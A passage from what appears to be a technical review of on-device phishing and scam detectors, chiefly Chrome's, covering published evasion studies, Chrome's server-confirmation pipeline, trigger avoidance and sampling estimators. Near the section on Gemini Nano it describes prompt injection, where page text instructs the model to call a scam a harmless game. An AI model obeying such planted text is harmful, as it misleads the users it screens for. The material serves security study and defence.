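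Mangal and colleagues then attacked cascades that other researchers had trained on two standard collections of small images. In the worst case, on handwritten digits, a cascade that was supposedly accurate and certified on 96% of test images stayed accurate on only 11% under attack. The best single model in that cascade had valid certificates for 96%. The attack was much less effective on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, where it succeeded on between 3% and 18% of the images that the cascade had certified and labelled correctly. Mangal and colleagues wrote that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best member. In their results, the attack pushed the cascade below that level in only 7 of 15 configurations, all on handwritten digits, though a stronger attack might have done so in more.

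The theorem doesn't carry over directly to server confirmation, because in Mangal and colleagues' cascades any model can settle the answer. Their attack also used every model in the chain and allowed only small changes to the image, whereas an attacker facing server confirmation may know nothing about the server's model and can redesign a page completely.

A system that reports an item only when both models flag it can have a valid certificate. No small change will get an item through if both models certify it as harmful, or get it reported if either certifies it as harmless. An attacker with a harmful item therefore has to beat only one model, and he can choose the local one, which he can test in private. Someone who wants a harmless item reported, to frame its owner or overwhelm the reviewers, has to beat both, including the one on the server.

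That second kind of attack is realistic. Abelson and colleagues recount that within 48 hours of code being published for NeuralHash, the perceptual hash in Apple's photo proposal, anonymous developers had created images whose hashes matched those of unrelated pictures. The server's independent hash was meant to reject such images. Server confirmation therefore cuts false positives but not false negatives, whether the errors are deliberate or accidental, although the server still has to process every false flag.

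Mangal and colleagues proposed weighted voting as a safer alternative to their cascades. Every model labels every input, and the certificate holds only if the models that could change their answer are too few to alter the result. They proved that this certificate is valid whenever the individual ones are. In their thought experiment, three models that were each robust on half the inputs were jointly robust on three-quarters, because the inputs they were robust on overlapped in the right way. *Certifying Ensembles* (Petrov et al., 2023) derives conditions under which a combination of robust models is more robust than any of its members, and conditions under which it is less robust. For an on-device detector, voting would mean sending every item to the server.

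*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives a more favourable result for cascades. Each classifier in its construction can abstain and leave the input to the next one, and with enough classifiers of sufficient quality, the chain's error under attack stays below any chosen level. But these classifiers pass on the inputs they can't classify reliably, whereas a local model with server confirmation passes on only the pages it flags as harmful, so a page it narrowly clears never reaches the server.

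Other researchers have studied attacks on the rule that decides which model handles an input. *Forced Deferral* (2026) altered images to make a small model less confident, so that the system sent more of them to a larger one. An attacker could use this to run up the operator's costs, but a phisher wants to keep inputs away from the larger model. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) covered both directions in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, showing that small changes to an input can send it to a less suitable model or human expert, or to one the attacker has picked. They also proposed training the allocation rule against the worst change within a fixed size, with mathematical guarantees.

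In an on-device detector, the local model's threshold determines which items go to the server, so this kind of training could make it harder for an attacker to keep an item from being sent. The guarantees apply only to changes within the chosen size, and a phisher can make larger ones.

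## Experiments on evading detectors that run on the device

In three studies published between 2016 and 2023, researchers altered a total of 540 phishing pages and got every one past the local model that Google's Chrome browser uses to detect phishing.

### Three attacks on Chrome's phishing classifier

Liang, Su and colleagues (2016), in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*, studied an early version of the model, which contained 2,130 rules that each raised or lowered a page's score. Chrome treated any page that scored below 0.5 as legitimate. It sent the address of a higher-scoring page to Google's Safe Browsing servers, and blocked the page only if they confirmed that it was phishing. Liang and colleagues noted that evading the model therefore also avoids the server's check.

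Google had encoded the model's features to hide their meaning. The team extracted the model from Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome, and worked out 84.8% of the rules completely and another 9.2% in part. They then altered 100 recent phishing pages in two ways, adding features typical of legitimate pages or removing suspicious ones. Each method got all 100 pages past the latest version of Chrome, usually with only a few changes. The score of one imitation bank login page fell from 0.9986 to 0.28.

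Google's developers had argued that a phisher couldn't disguise a page from their server-side classifier without making it less useful or less like the original. Liang and colleagues replied that this doesn't hold for a local model, because a phisher who knows its rules can choose changes that visitors won't notice. They didn't test a defence. They thought that making the browser's code harder to analyse would slow an attacker down but not stop him, and they called protecting local classifiers an open problem.

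In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed with an example that the 2016 method could visibly damage a page. Their own method left no visible trace. They ran 3,000 phishing sites through Chrome's classifier, which flagged only 305, and used those 305 to compare three attackers. The first knew most of the rules and their weights, the second knew the rules but not the weights, and the third knew neither but could see the score of any page that attacker tested.

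All three got all 305 pages past the model. The pages still worked, and screenshots taken before and after the changes were identical. The team also tried some of the altered pages on TrafficLight, a browser add-on from the security company Bitdefender that does part of its processing in the cloud. TrafficLight had detected only 32 of the 305 original pages, so they used the altered versions of those 32.

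| What the attacker knows | Evaded Chrome's local model | Average changes per page | Average computing time | Also evaded TrafficLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 305 of 305 | 1.3 | 0.06 seconds | 0 of 32 |
| Rules only | 305 of 305 | 6.0 | 0.15 seconds | 16 of 32 |
| Scores only | 305 of 305 | 5.0 | 0.24 seconds | 26 of 32 |

The averages combine the results that Lei and colleagues published for separate score ranges. The last row's averages exclude seven pages that each needed at least 543 further changes.

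Google had described retraining the model every day and sending new weights to browsers. The attacker who knows only the rules matters because they don't have to recover the new weights after each update.

Lei and colleagues also built a defence, Pelican, which compares each new page's structure with that of recently detected phishing pages and warns the user if they are very similar. It caught all 915 altered pages, three made from each original, but in this test Pelican could compare every altered page with its original. A phisher who tests drafts privately never exposes the original, and Lei and colleagues acknowledged that Pelican is weak against someone who creates the evasive version directly. It would be more useful against phishers who modify pages already in circulation.

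They also tried switching off some of the rules that attackers could exploit most easily. For the highest-scoring pages, this raised the average number of changes an attacker needed from about 1,300 to 3,000, and it didn't cause the model to misclassify any of the original phishing pages or 15,000 legitimate ones. But the increase is a modest obstacle, because software makes the changes automatically.

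By 2023 Google had added a second local model, a neural network that classifies a shrunken screenshot of the page. To evade it, a phisher has to change how the page looks, which could put victims off. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) extracted this model from the browser's memory and got all 135 of their test phishing pages past it. The model had previously flagged every one of these pages, which included imitations of PayPal, Outlook and Netflix. For 20 of the pages, they also had to evade the older classifier, and the 2016 method still worked on it.

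Preparing a page on a computer without a graphics processor took 10.7 minutes on average and 88 minutes at most. The altered pages still worked but had faint marks that could pass for dust on the screen. The team showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students for five seconds each and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students located a change in 34% of their answers on altered pages, and reported a change that wasn't there in 33% of their answers on originals. These rates aren't directly comparable, because an answer on an altered page counted as correct only if it identified the right area, but they suggest the changes were hard to spot even for people looking for them.

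Miao and colleagues then tried two defences:

- *Retraining.* After training on 50 of the altered pages, the model caught all of the other 85.
- *Filtering.* Smoothing the screenshot before classifying it allowed the original model to catch 92 of the 135.

The retraining result suggests that a provider can make up for the server's lack of examples by attacking its own model and training on the results. But this may not protect against methods the provider hasn't thought of, and Miao and colleagues didn't test either defence against an attacker who had a copy of the hardened model. Both tests used only altered phishing pages, so they don't show whether the defences would cause more false positives. The team expected attackers to find new methods and advised Google not to keep the same weights for long.

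### Models in phone apps and the PhishLang extension

Many other apps expose their local models, as Chrome does. *NeuroDeX* (2025), which presents a tool for reconstructing models from compiled programs, cites an earlier finding that 41% of apps with machine-learning models don't protect them. Researchers could still extract 66% of the models in the apps that do.

Many developers also adapt a publicly available model to their task. An attacker who extracts the adapted model can identify the public one and use it to prepare an attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI in mobile apps, reports that one team successfully attacked 38 of 53 Android apps this way. The result shows how exposed such models are, but the apps had AI features in general and were not specifically detectors of harmful content, so it doesn't measure how often a scam or an illegal image would get through.

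An altered malware app also has to keep working. *DroidBreaker* (2026) attacked Android malware detectors with full knowledge of the models, and 46 of 50 altered apps still ran. The alterations increased app size by an average of only 0.17%.

*PhishLang*, the phishing detector that runs entirely on the user's machine, reads a page's code with a small language model of about 25 million parameters. Its developers tested it on 6,725 phishing pages, using 15 kinds of alteration that preserve a page's appearance and function. An automated attacker could try up to 35 versions of each page, using the model's score to choose the next change. The model missed 899 of the altered pages, or 13%. It would probably have missed some of these without the alterations, since it ordinarily caught about 96% of phishing pages.

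The developers then changed how the software reads a page's code and retrained the model on altered pages, which reduced the misses to 91, or 1.4%. Pages that relied on deceptive scripts remained the hardest to detect, and the model still missed 29 of 198. Further training on 411 new examples and their altered versions raised the detection rate for that group to 97%.

PhishLang did much better than the detectors in any of the Chrome studies, but it also faced a much weaker attacker. PhishLang is open source, so anyone can download the model, inspect its weights and test a page against it as often as he likes. The developers justified testing general-purpose evasions by arguing that real phishers prefer evasions that work against many detectors to ones designed for a particular model. Their test is good evidence that PhishLang resists general-purpose evasions, but it doesn't measure how the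 model would fare against someone who targeted it.

Evasion is simpler against language models that look for scams in messages, because a scammer can reword the message. *Scam Shield* (2025) noted a lack of comprehensive benchmarks for scams altered in this way. It assembled 20,000 ordinary scams, altered scams and harmless messages, and proposed a detector that combines a vote among several simpler models with a specially trained language model of 8 billion parameters. That language model is about 300 times the size of PhishLang's, which would make it hard to run on many phones. *Scam Shield* didn't test a deployed phone or browser product, so its results are weak evidence of how well the local language models now checking for scams in such products resist rewording.

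### How much the weights add

In Lei and colleagues' experiment, knowing the weights did not change the success rate, but it reduced the number of changes per page from about five to one or two and saved a fraction of a second.

However, even the attacker who knew neither rules nor weights could read the model's score after every change. Chrome doesn't show users this score, so the researchers compiled their own copy of the browser with an extra instruction to print it. They could do this only because the model ran on their machine. A remote service that returned just "phishing" or "not phishing" would have given them much less information. Lei and colleagues left attacks without access to scores or weights for future work.

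An attacker who has a neural network's weights can calculate which small changes to an input will lower the score most, instead of finding them by trial and error. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), a study of recovering weights by measuring a device's power use, compared three kinds of copy for attacking an image classifier. An exact copy worked better than a substitute the attacker had trained. An approximate copy recovered from the device worked as well as the exact one, so an attacker doesn't need to recover every weight precisely.

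*SoK* notes that apps usually store models in a compact format that can classify an input but can't perform the calculations an attacker wants, which makes it hard to do better than attacks based on similar models. Chrome's image classifier was in such a format, but Miao and colleagues rebuilt it in one that supported the calculations. The rebuilt version agreed with the original on all 20 pages in a trial. The compact format therefore adds work for the attacker but isn't a reliable defence.

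Attackers who can only send queries also often succeed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes one query-only method that succeeded 66.6% of the time on average across ten real apps. Another evaded Drebin, an Android malware detector, 99% of the time with an average of 77 queries, while earlier methods had needed more than 1,000. The reviewed experiments used different apps and different measures of success, so the gap between a query-only result and one based on an extracted model doesn't measure how much access to the weights helps an attacker.

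The experiments suggest that having the weights lets an attacker evade a detector faster and with smaller changes, but that he can often succeed without them. The greater advantage of having the model on his own device is that he can make all his attempts in private.

### Whether the server would have caught the altered pages

The Chrome studies show that the altered pages avoided a local flag, but not that the server's model would have missed them. Miao and colleagues ran their tests on their own web server, using a browser modified to classify pages at local addresses, which Chrome normally skips.

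The TrafficLight results give some idea of how a second detector might have handled the altered pages. TrafficLight caught all 32 pages made with knowledge of Chrome's rules and weights. Lei and colleagues explained that these pages had only a few changes, aimed at weaknesses specific to Chrome's model. The attacker who had only the scores made changes that depended less on Chrome's rules, and TrafficLight caught just 6 of that attacker's 32 pages.

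The attacker who knew the most about the local model produced the pages that a second detector could most easily have caught. Server confirmation doesn't expose him to that risk, because pages the local model misses are never sent to the server. If the provider found another way to get those pages to its server, he would have to make broader changes, and he couldn't test them privately against the server's model. The sample is small, and nobody outside Bitdefender knows how TrafficLight reaches its verdicts, so 6 out of 32 isn't a reliable estimate for Google's servers. It does show that a server won't necessarily catch the evasive pages it receives.

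The 100% success rates also apply only to the pages tested. Lei and colleagues and Miao and colleagues both started with pages that Chrome's model had flagged, since the others needed no alteration. Even if the 135 pages in the 2023 study had been a random sample of flagged pages, the result would be statistically compatible with about 2% of all flagged pages resisting the attack. More importantly, the results may be out of date, because each study attacked the version of Chrome available at the time. A provider can change its model or add new ones, as Google did between the second study and the third.

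### What evasion costs a phisher

Laboratory experiments can show that evasion is possible, but the share of harmful items that evade in practice, *a*, depends on how many attackers find it worthwhile. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) argued in *SpacePhish* that research on phishing detectors had paid too little attention to this. Phishing costs little, and most attempts fail. A page that avoids detection still has to persuade a visitor to type in a password, so a phisher may gain more by sending another thousand emails than by analysing a browser's detector.

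Apruzzese and colleagues tested 18 detectors against 12 attacks, including simple ones in which a phisher edits his own site with limited knowledge of the detector. Their realistic attacks reduced detection by between 3% and 10%, and some detectors showed no statistically significant loss against the most realistic ones. These figures are probably a better guide than the Chrome studies to what a typical phisher would achieve with little effort. Apruzzese and colleagues considered it unlikely, though not impossible, that a phisher would reverse engineer a whole detector.

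But most of the work of reverse engineering comes at the start. Lei and colleagues needed 12.3 hours of computing to recover most of the rules in Chrome's model, and then less than a second for each page. Spread over 1,000 pages, that is about 45 seconds a page, and the attacker who used only scores didn't need the 12 hours. Developing the method takes skill and is more expensive, but one person can do it and sell the resulting tool to many phishers. Chrome's billions of users also make its model a more rewarding target than most. The argument that phishers won't design an attack for one particular model is therefore weakest for the most widely used browser.

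Evasion helps an attacker more when the detector is better. Chrome's model flagged about 10% of the phishing sites that Lei and colleagues collected. If that rate held generally and the server confirmed every flag, a phisher with 100 pages would lose about 10. Perfect evasion would increase his surviving pages from about 90 to 100, a gain of about 11%. In the hypothetical service described earlier, the two checks together catch 85.5% of harmful items, so perfect evasion would increase the survivors from 14.5 per 100 to 100, almost seven times as many.

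A phisher facing a weak local model thus has little reason to adapt, so a low *a* may partly reflect how many pages get through without being adapted. An operator who improves the local model should expect *a* to rise as evasion becomes more profitable. If the operator measures sensitivity before releasing the new model, on pages that nobody has adapted to evade it, the result will then overstate how many phishing pages the system catches after release.

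## Chrome's phishing detection as a deployed case

The evasion studies tested Chrome's local models in isolation. Evidence on how the whole system handles ordinary phishing pages comes mainly from Chromium's source code and a study that followed Chrome's detector between 2019 and 2023.

Chrome's phishing detection depends heavily on which protection level the user has chosen. According to Google's *Choose your Safe Browsing protection level in Chrome*, standard protection, the default, covers known dangers, while enhanced protection also covers potential new ones. Chrome runs more checks and sends Google more data under enhanced protection.

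### From page load to report

When a page loads, Chrome first decides whether to score it at all. The code of Chromium as it stood in July 2025 skips:

- anything other than an ordinary web page loaded over HTTP or HTTPS
- pages on a private network or on the device itself
- every page in an incognito window
- addresses that an employer's policy exempts or that appear on Google's lists of known-safe sites
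- every page, once the browser has used up its daily allowance of reports.

A page that passes these checks goes to the local models. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) describes two of them. The content model scores the page's address, structure and wording, and the visual model scores its appearance. Chrome compares the scores with thresholds that it downloads from Google and flags the page if either score exceeds its threshold. Chrome therefore applies the OR rule to the two local models, and it applies the AND rule to the local flag and the server's verdict.

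If neither model flags the page, Chrome normally sends nothing. The exceptions are a tiny random sample, scans that the server requests, and certain page behaviours that trigger a report under enhanced protection.

If a model flags the page, Chrome sends a report to Google Safe Browsing. The report contains the page's address, without the parameters at the end, and features such as the number of resources the page loads and whether it contains words typical of phishing. Under enhanced protection, Chrome adds the chain of pages that led the user there. Pourmohamad and colleagues pointed out that even an address may be sensitive when the flag is wrong.

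Nobody outside Google can see how the server classifies a page. Pourmohamad and colleagues suspected that it analyses the report and may visit the page itself. If the server classifies the page as phishing, Google adds the address to the Safe Browsing blocklist. Firefox, Safari and Opera also use this list, so a confirmed flag from one person's browser can protect many other people.

### Whether a warning needs the server's agreement

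Pourmohamad and colleagues gave two different accounts of Chrome's phishing warning. In one, Chrome warns the user as soon as a local score passes its threshold, and sends the report at the same time. In the other, the server makes the final decision and then blocks the page. If the first account is right, the server keeps false positives off the blocklist but can't prevent a false warning to the first visitor.

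The code supports the second account. According to a description in Chromium, Chrome requests a "final verdict" from Safe Browsing and shows a full-page warning if Safe Browsing confirms that the page is dangerous. The function that displays the warning uses the verdict in the server's reply and ignores the local score. Liang and colleagues described the same rule in 2016, so it probably also applied to the versions that Pourmohamad and colleagues studied.

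Chrome also can't show a warning unless the server's reply arrives. If the network fails or the server returns an error, the code treats the page as harmless. If the user moves to another page before the reply comes, Chrome drops the warning, though the server still receives the report.

Chrome can also miss phishing pages because it limits how many reports a browser can send in 24 hours. The default limit is three, although Google can set a different one for users with enhanced protection. Once a browser reaches its limit, Chrome stops scoring pages until the oldest report is a day old.

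A local false positive can therefore cause a false negative. At the hypothetical service's 1% false positive rate, 300 harmless pages opened in a day would produce three wrong flags on average. The server might correct all three, but Chrome wouldn't check a phishing page the person opened later that day. Chrome's real rate is probably much lower, and the known-safe lists exempt many popular sites. Still, a more sensitive local model with more false positives would use up the allowance sooner.

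Chrome also stores the server's verdicts, keeping "phishing" for 30 minutes and "not phishing" for a day. Until a verdict expires, Chrome doesn't rescore that address when the user reloads it. If the server rejects a correct flag, Chrome won't check the address again at page load for a day.

### How many phishing pages the local model flagged

Pourmohamad and colleagues tested the detector on real phishing sites from PhishTank, a public collection of phishing addresses. In May 2020 they opened 300 of these sites, and on 34% of them Chrome never produced a score. The browser's logs gave these reasons:

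| Reason | Share of the unscored pages |
|---|---|
| The model failed to load | 37% |
| Chrome failed to capture the page again, or the page did not reload | 22% |
| Chrome failed to extract features of the page's structure | 11% |
| The scoring component failed to load | 7% |
| Unknown | the rest |

An attacker can cause the third of these failures on purpose. Chrome allowed half a second to extract a page's features and stopped if extraction took longer. The team confirmed that a phisher could exceed the limit by filling a page with a huge number of elements. The phisher wouldn't need the local weights or any knowledge of which features the model uses. In the July 2025 code, a failed extraction still ends the check without a report.

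The study's logs don't fully support its claim that the 34% is evidence of real attackers using such bypasses. At least 44% of the failures happened because Chrome hadn't loaded its own model or scoring component. Only about 11 of the 300 pages failed while Chrome was extracting structural features, and it's impossible to tell from the logs whether anyone built those pages to cause the failure. Loading failures may also be less common in a browser that has been running for hours than in one that researchers have just started.

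The figures for pages that did get a score are inconsistent. According to the text, Chrome correctly identified 14% of them in May 2020. In a chart of six successive versions, the miss rate for that month is 96%, so the model caught only 4%. In another passage, the rate improves from "0.02%" to "0.14%" between an early version and the last one. This presumably means from 2% to 14%, which would make 14% the result for 2023.

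The samples may explain part of the difference, since the chart used 100 new sites for each version and the other test used 300. But chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 14% and 4%. Results from Lei and colleagues slightly favour the higher figure for 2020. If Chrome scored 66% of the pages and flagged 14% of those, it flagged about 9% of all the pages, which is close to the 10% they found in their own collection of 3,000 sites.

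Unscored pages add a factor to the earlier formula. If c is the share of phishing pages that the local model gets to score, then

final sensitivity = c × s1 × s2

where s1 now covers only scored pages. With c = 0.66 and s1 = 0.14, a perfect server would catch 28 of the 300 pages. With s1 = 0.04, it would catch 8. The hypothetical service, with its local sensitivity of 0.90, was generous by comparison.

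Pourmohamad and colleagues deliberately left false positives out of their evaluation, so the study provides evidence about what the local model misses but not about how many wrong flags the server corrects.

### Changing thresholds and a small model

Until September 2020, Chrome's content model used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Google then began sending the threshold to browsers with the model, and the team recorded values of about 0.9, then 0.2, then 0.5 again. The model also changed and its scores shifted, so these values don't show whether the detector became stricter or more lenient. A score of 0.3 under one model may indicate as much suspicion as 0.8 under another. The miss rate stayed high at every setting the team tested.

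Sending the threshold separately lets Google adjust the detector without waiting for a new version of the browser. Every browser downloads the threshold, so it isn't secret.

The team inferred four constraints on such a model from Chrome's design. It must use only information on the device, be simple, run fast, and work against phishing in general. They then checked 25 academic papers on phishing against these constraints. They set nine aside as irrelevant to the task and found that each of the other sixteen broke at least one constraint. For instance, one detector took about 0.8 seconds on a harmless page and 3 seconds on a malicious one, while Chrome's limit is half a second.

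The researchers inferred these constraints from the code rather than from requirements Google stated, and "simple" is a loose criterion. Still, the constraints help explain why Google, despite its resources, had such a weak first stage.

### Test sites that nobody reported

The team also tested whether local detection leads Google to blocklist a site. They built harmless copies of phishing sites, put each on a new .com domain, and checked for seven days whether Chrome blocked it. They reported some sites directly to Google Safe Browsing and left the others for Chrome to detect. Some sites used *cloaking*, showing harmless content to crawlers and the phishing page to ordinary visitors.

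In May 2020 they used 14 groups of 35 sites. Added up, their results were:

| How Google could learn of the sites | Sites | Blocklisted on desktop Chrome | Blocklisted on mobile Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only through Chrome's own detection | 175 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct report, no cloaking | 140 | 137 | 130 |
| Direct report, with cloaking | 175 | 173 | 35 |

On desktop, Google blocklisted 310 of the 315 sites that the team reported and 1 of the 175 that the team left for Chrome to detect. Among the reported sites, local detection made no measurable difference to blocklisting. Google blocklisted 104 of the 105 sites in the three groups where the team had switched off the content model.

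Smaller tests in 2021 gave similar results. The team reported its findings to Google in February 2021, and Google agreed with them and said it was working on improvements. A test that July found the same problems.

By April 2023 Chrome had the visual model as well, and local detection had begun to make a difference. This time the team reported none of the sites:

| Type of page | Protection level | Cloaking | Blocklisted, of 35 |
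|---|---|---|---|
| Login form, random address | Standard | No | 18 |
| Login form, suspicious address | Standard | No | 16 |
| Login form, random address | Enhanced | No | 23 |
| Login form, random address | Standard | Yes | 1 |
| Login form, suspicious address | Enhanced | Yes | 3 |
| No login form at first | Standard | No | 0 |
| No login form at first | Enhanced | No | 0 |

Desktop and mobile Chrome gave the same totals. Enhanced protection did somewhat better than standard protection on ordinary login pages (23 of 35 sites against 18 of 35), but the difference could easily be chance.

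The blocks also came late. None of the sites was on the blocklist within 30 minutes, and only 10% of the uncloaked login sites were on it within an hour. The median delay for sites that Chrome detected was 110 minutes. Earlier research that the team cites found that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before it is on a blocklist. The delay matters less to visitors whose own browser flags the page, because Chrome warns them as soon as the server confirms the flag. The experiment measured only the protection other users get.

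The last two rows of the table suggest a very easy way to evade detection. The 70 pages in those rows asked the visitor to scan a QR code or take some other step before leading to a login form, and Google blocklisted none of them. Pourmohamad and colleagues suspected that the detector relied too heavily on login forms. A phisher could discover this by trial and error, without extracting a model.

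### Where the missing sites were lost

The 2020 experiment can't establish how many phishing sites are missed because local flags need server confirmation. The server recognised 98% of the sites when somebody sent them to it, but almost none when detection depended on a local flag. The researchers saw only whether a site reached the blocklist. If it didn't, the local model might have cleared it, or it might have flagged the site and the server might have rejected the flag.

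The daily limit of three reports may be another cause. If the 2020 browser had the same limit and the team opened many test sites from one browser profile, Chrome would have stopped scoring pages after the first few flags. Google may also examine direct reports more thoroughly than automatic ones, in which case the 98% overstates how many of the sites the server would have confirmed after a local flag.

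The low detection rates in the PhishTank tests make local misses the most likely explanation for much of the 2020 result. The 2023 results for cloaked sites suggest that the server also missed some phishing sites that the local model had flagged. A visitor's browser should receive the same login page with or without cloaking, so the local model should flag both kinds of site about equally often. Yet Google blocklisted 57 of the 105 uncloaked login sites and only 4 of the 70 cloaked ones. If the server visited the cloaked sites before deciding, it may have received the harmless version and rejected a correct flag.

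Resistance to cloaking is one of the main reasons to run a detector in the browser. Detection loses that advantage if the server must load the phishing page itself before confirming a flag.

The explanation remains uncertain. The team used more than one phishing kit in 2023, so the pages may have differed between groups. Google also had some way of dealing with cloaking, at least for sites reported to it directly, since it blocklisted 173 of 175 such sites on desktop in 2020. Google could settle the matter from its own records by counting how many flags its server received for these sites and how many it rejected.

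### The language model added in 2025

In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would use Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on the user's device, to help detect tech support scams. These are pages that pretend the computer has a serious fault and urge the visitor to phone a fake helpline. Bawa and colleagues described this system.

Running a language model on every page would be slow, so Chrome runs one only after a trigger. The July 2025 Chromium code has two triggers, both limited to enhanced protection. One is a server command to scan the page. The other is a request from the page for *keyboard lock*, a browser function that lets a page capture keys such as Escape. Keyboard lock has legitimate uses in games, but a scammer can use it to make a full-screen warning hard to close.

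After a trigger, the process runs as follows:

1. Chrome makes the usual preliminary checks and runs its older local models.
2. It passes the text of the page to the language model.
3. The language model returns the brand that the page presents and the page's apparent intent.
4. Chrome adds these to the report and sends it to Safe Browsing.
5. Chrome shows a warning if the server's reply identifies the page as phishing or a scam.

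In this process, the trigger determines whether Chrome reports a page to the server. Chrome sends the report whatever brand and intent the language model returns, and even if it returns nothing. A low score from the older models doesn't stop the report either, because the code requires a local flag only for ordinary page-load scans.

The trigger therefore replaces the local flag as the first stage, and it likewise limits how many scams this route can catch. If 60% of scam pages requested keyboard lock and the server confirmed 95% of the resulting reports, this route would catch 57% of scams. A better language model could raise the 95%, but it would not help this route catch the 40% of pages that never request keyboard lock. Those pages still go through the ordinary scan at page load, so the new route supplements that scan without lowering its detection rate, unless the extra reports use up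 the daily allowance.

A scammer can read the list of triggers in Chromium's public code and avoid them without any machine learning. Avoiding the keyboard lock trigger makes a tech support scam less effective, because a page that doesn't capture the keyboard is easier to leave. But a fake bank login page doesn't need keyboard lock, so the trigger offers little protection against ordinary phishing.

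In the same version of the code, if the user has enhanced protection, Chrome also sends a report when a page asks for permission to show notifications, asks to control the mouse pointer, or makes the phone vibrate. None of these triggers starts the language model, but each causes a report to the server without a local flag.

Bawa and colleagues themselves named two possible exploits of the language model, prompt injection and timing bypass. In prompt injection, the scammer puts instructions to the model in the page's text, such as to describe the page as a harmless game. Timing bypass presumably means showing innocent text when Chrome reads the page and the scam a few seconds later.

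The scammer can test injected text in private, but fooling the language model helps him less than evading the older classifier would. It corrupts only one piece of evidence, and the server still receives the page's address and other features. To hide the page from the server, he has to avoid the trigger, for example by delaying the request for keyboard lock until the victim has already phoned.

### Changes in 2026

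Google has kept adding triggers. Chromium's June 2026 code includes trigger types for pages that go full screen, copy text to the clipboard, contain a credit card form, or look very similar to a known target, and another for pages that the user reports. An August 2026 list of Chromium feature switches adds one for a scan when the user clicks into a password field.

Some of these triggers are harder to avoid than keyboard lock because the phisher needs the features that set them off. A page that steals card numbers needs somewhere for the victim to type them, so the phisher can't leave out the form as he can keyboard lock. He could try to disguise the form so that Chrome doesn't recognise it, and he could again test this privately.

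The triggers may not send every such page to the server. The switches for credit card forms include settings to report only a percentage of the forms and to ignore sites the user has visited often. Each setting saves traffic and protects some privacy, but it can also keep a harmful page from reaching the server.

The same list contains a switch described as "Deprecation of page load triggers for SSB users", which was also in Chromium's June list. SSB appears to stand for standard Safe Browsing, the default level. The switch shows that developers have prepared to end page-load scanning for these users, but the lists don't show its default setting or whether Google has turned it on. Google can also change such switches remotely for some or all users. The change is therefore best treated as planned, with no confirmation as of August 2026 that it has taken effect.

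In the 2025 code, the page-load scan is the only part of this system that works under standard protection, the default setting. If Google makes the change, browsers on that setting would stop detecting unknown phishing pages locally, unless some of the new triggers also work under standard protection. They would rely on blocklists, and would benefit from flags in other people's browsers only after Google had confirmed the flags and updated the list. In the 2023 experiment, that usually took more than an hour.

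The June list also had a switch for retiring the "DOM model", which appears to be the content model that Liang and colleagues and Lei and colleagues evaded. The switch was gone by August. Developers usually remove a switch once a change is complete or abandoned, so its removal could mean either. If Google has retired the model, the 2016 and 2020 attacks no longer apply directly to Chrome, although the attack on the visual model might still.

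Another switch in the August list would make Chrome on Android use a language model on Google's server for scam detection instead of the one on the phone. This would keep the server model's weights from attackers, but the trigger would still run on the phone, so a scam page that doesn't set it off would never reach the server's model.

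## Random sampling of items the local model cleared

A provider can have each device send the server a small random fraction of the items its local model cleared. The *sampling rate* is the chance that any one cleared item goes to the server. Sampling lets the provider estimate how much harmful content the local model misses and notice a large campaign. It rarely catches any particular harmful item, because nearly every cleared item stays on the device at any practical sampling rate.

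### Why flagged items reveal nothing about misses

Suppose the hypothetical service's users encounter 1,000 harmful items on Monday and the local model flags 900. On Tuesday they encounter 9,000, and the model again flags 900. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 10%, but the server's records look the same because it receives 900 harmful items on both days.

Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. A patient with a positive test usually goes on to a biopsy, which settles whether the disease is there. A patient with a negative test usually goes home. If researchers then calculate sensitivity from the biopsied patients alone, they leave out most of the people the test missed, and the test looks better than it is. Begg and Greenes (1983) gave the standard correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. Applied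 to a local model, it starts from this identity:

sensitivity = (F × h) ÷ (F × h + C × m)

F is the number of flagged items, and h is the share of them that is harmful. C is the number of cleared items, and m is the share of those that is harmful. The operator can count F, and can also count C if devices report totals. It can measure h by examining the flagged items. In the example, F is 100,890, C is 9,899,110 and h is 0.9%. Only m is unknown, and without it the sensitivity could be almost anything.

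Begg and Greenes estimated m from the few negative patients who did have the definitive examination, then applied it to all the negatives. This works if, among patients with the same test result and the same recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to examine was unrelated to who was ill. The condition fails if doctors order biopsies for negative patients who look unwell and the records don't show how unwell they looked. Random selection satisfies it. Under strict server confirmation, nobody examines any negatives, so m can't be estimated this way.

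Machine-learning researchers call a similar difficulty *selective labels*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses the example of bail. When a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether the defendant returns, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. The judge's decisions determine which outcomes are known, so it's hard to compare the judge with an algorithm that would have released different people.

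Selective labels also distort training. An operator who retrains the local model on the server's verdicts has plenty of corrected false positives and no corrected misses. Treating all cleared items as harmless to get more training data would make things worse. In the example, it would mislabel 100 of the 1,000 harmful items. If half of the harmful items evade the local model, it would mislabel 550, and retraining would teach the model that the evading pages are safe.

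### Estimating the misses from a sample

To use a random sample, the operator weights each examined item by 1 divided by its chance of selection, a method called *inverse-probability weighting*. Every flagged item goes to the server, so each counts once. If devices send 1 in 1,000 cleared items, each harmful item in the sample counts as 1,000, because on average it represents 999 other harmful items that stayed on their devices.

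Google's programmers have used the same idea for network errors. Chromium's *Domain Reliability* describes a change to a system that reports a random sample of web requests. The programmers added the sampling rate to each report so that the collector could estimate how many requests were not reported.

If the hypothetical service sampled 1 in 1,000 cleared items, it would send the server about 9,900 extra items a day, a tenth as many as it already escalates. With 100 ordinary misses a day, the sample would contain one every ten days on average. The server would also raise about 99 false alarms a day, because it wrongly flags 1% of harmless items.

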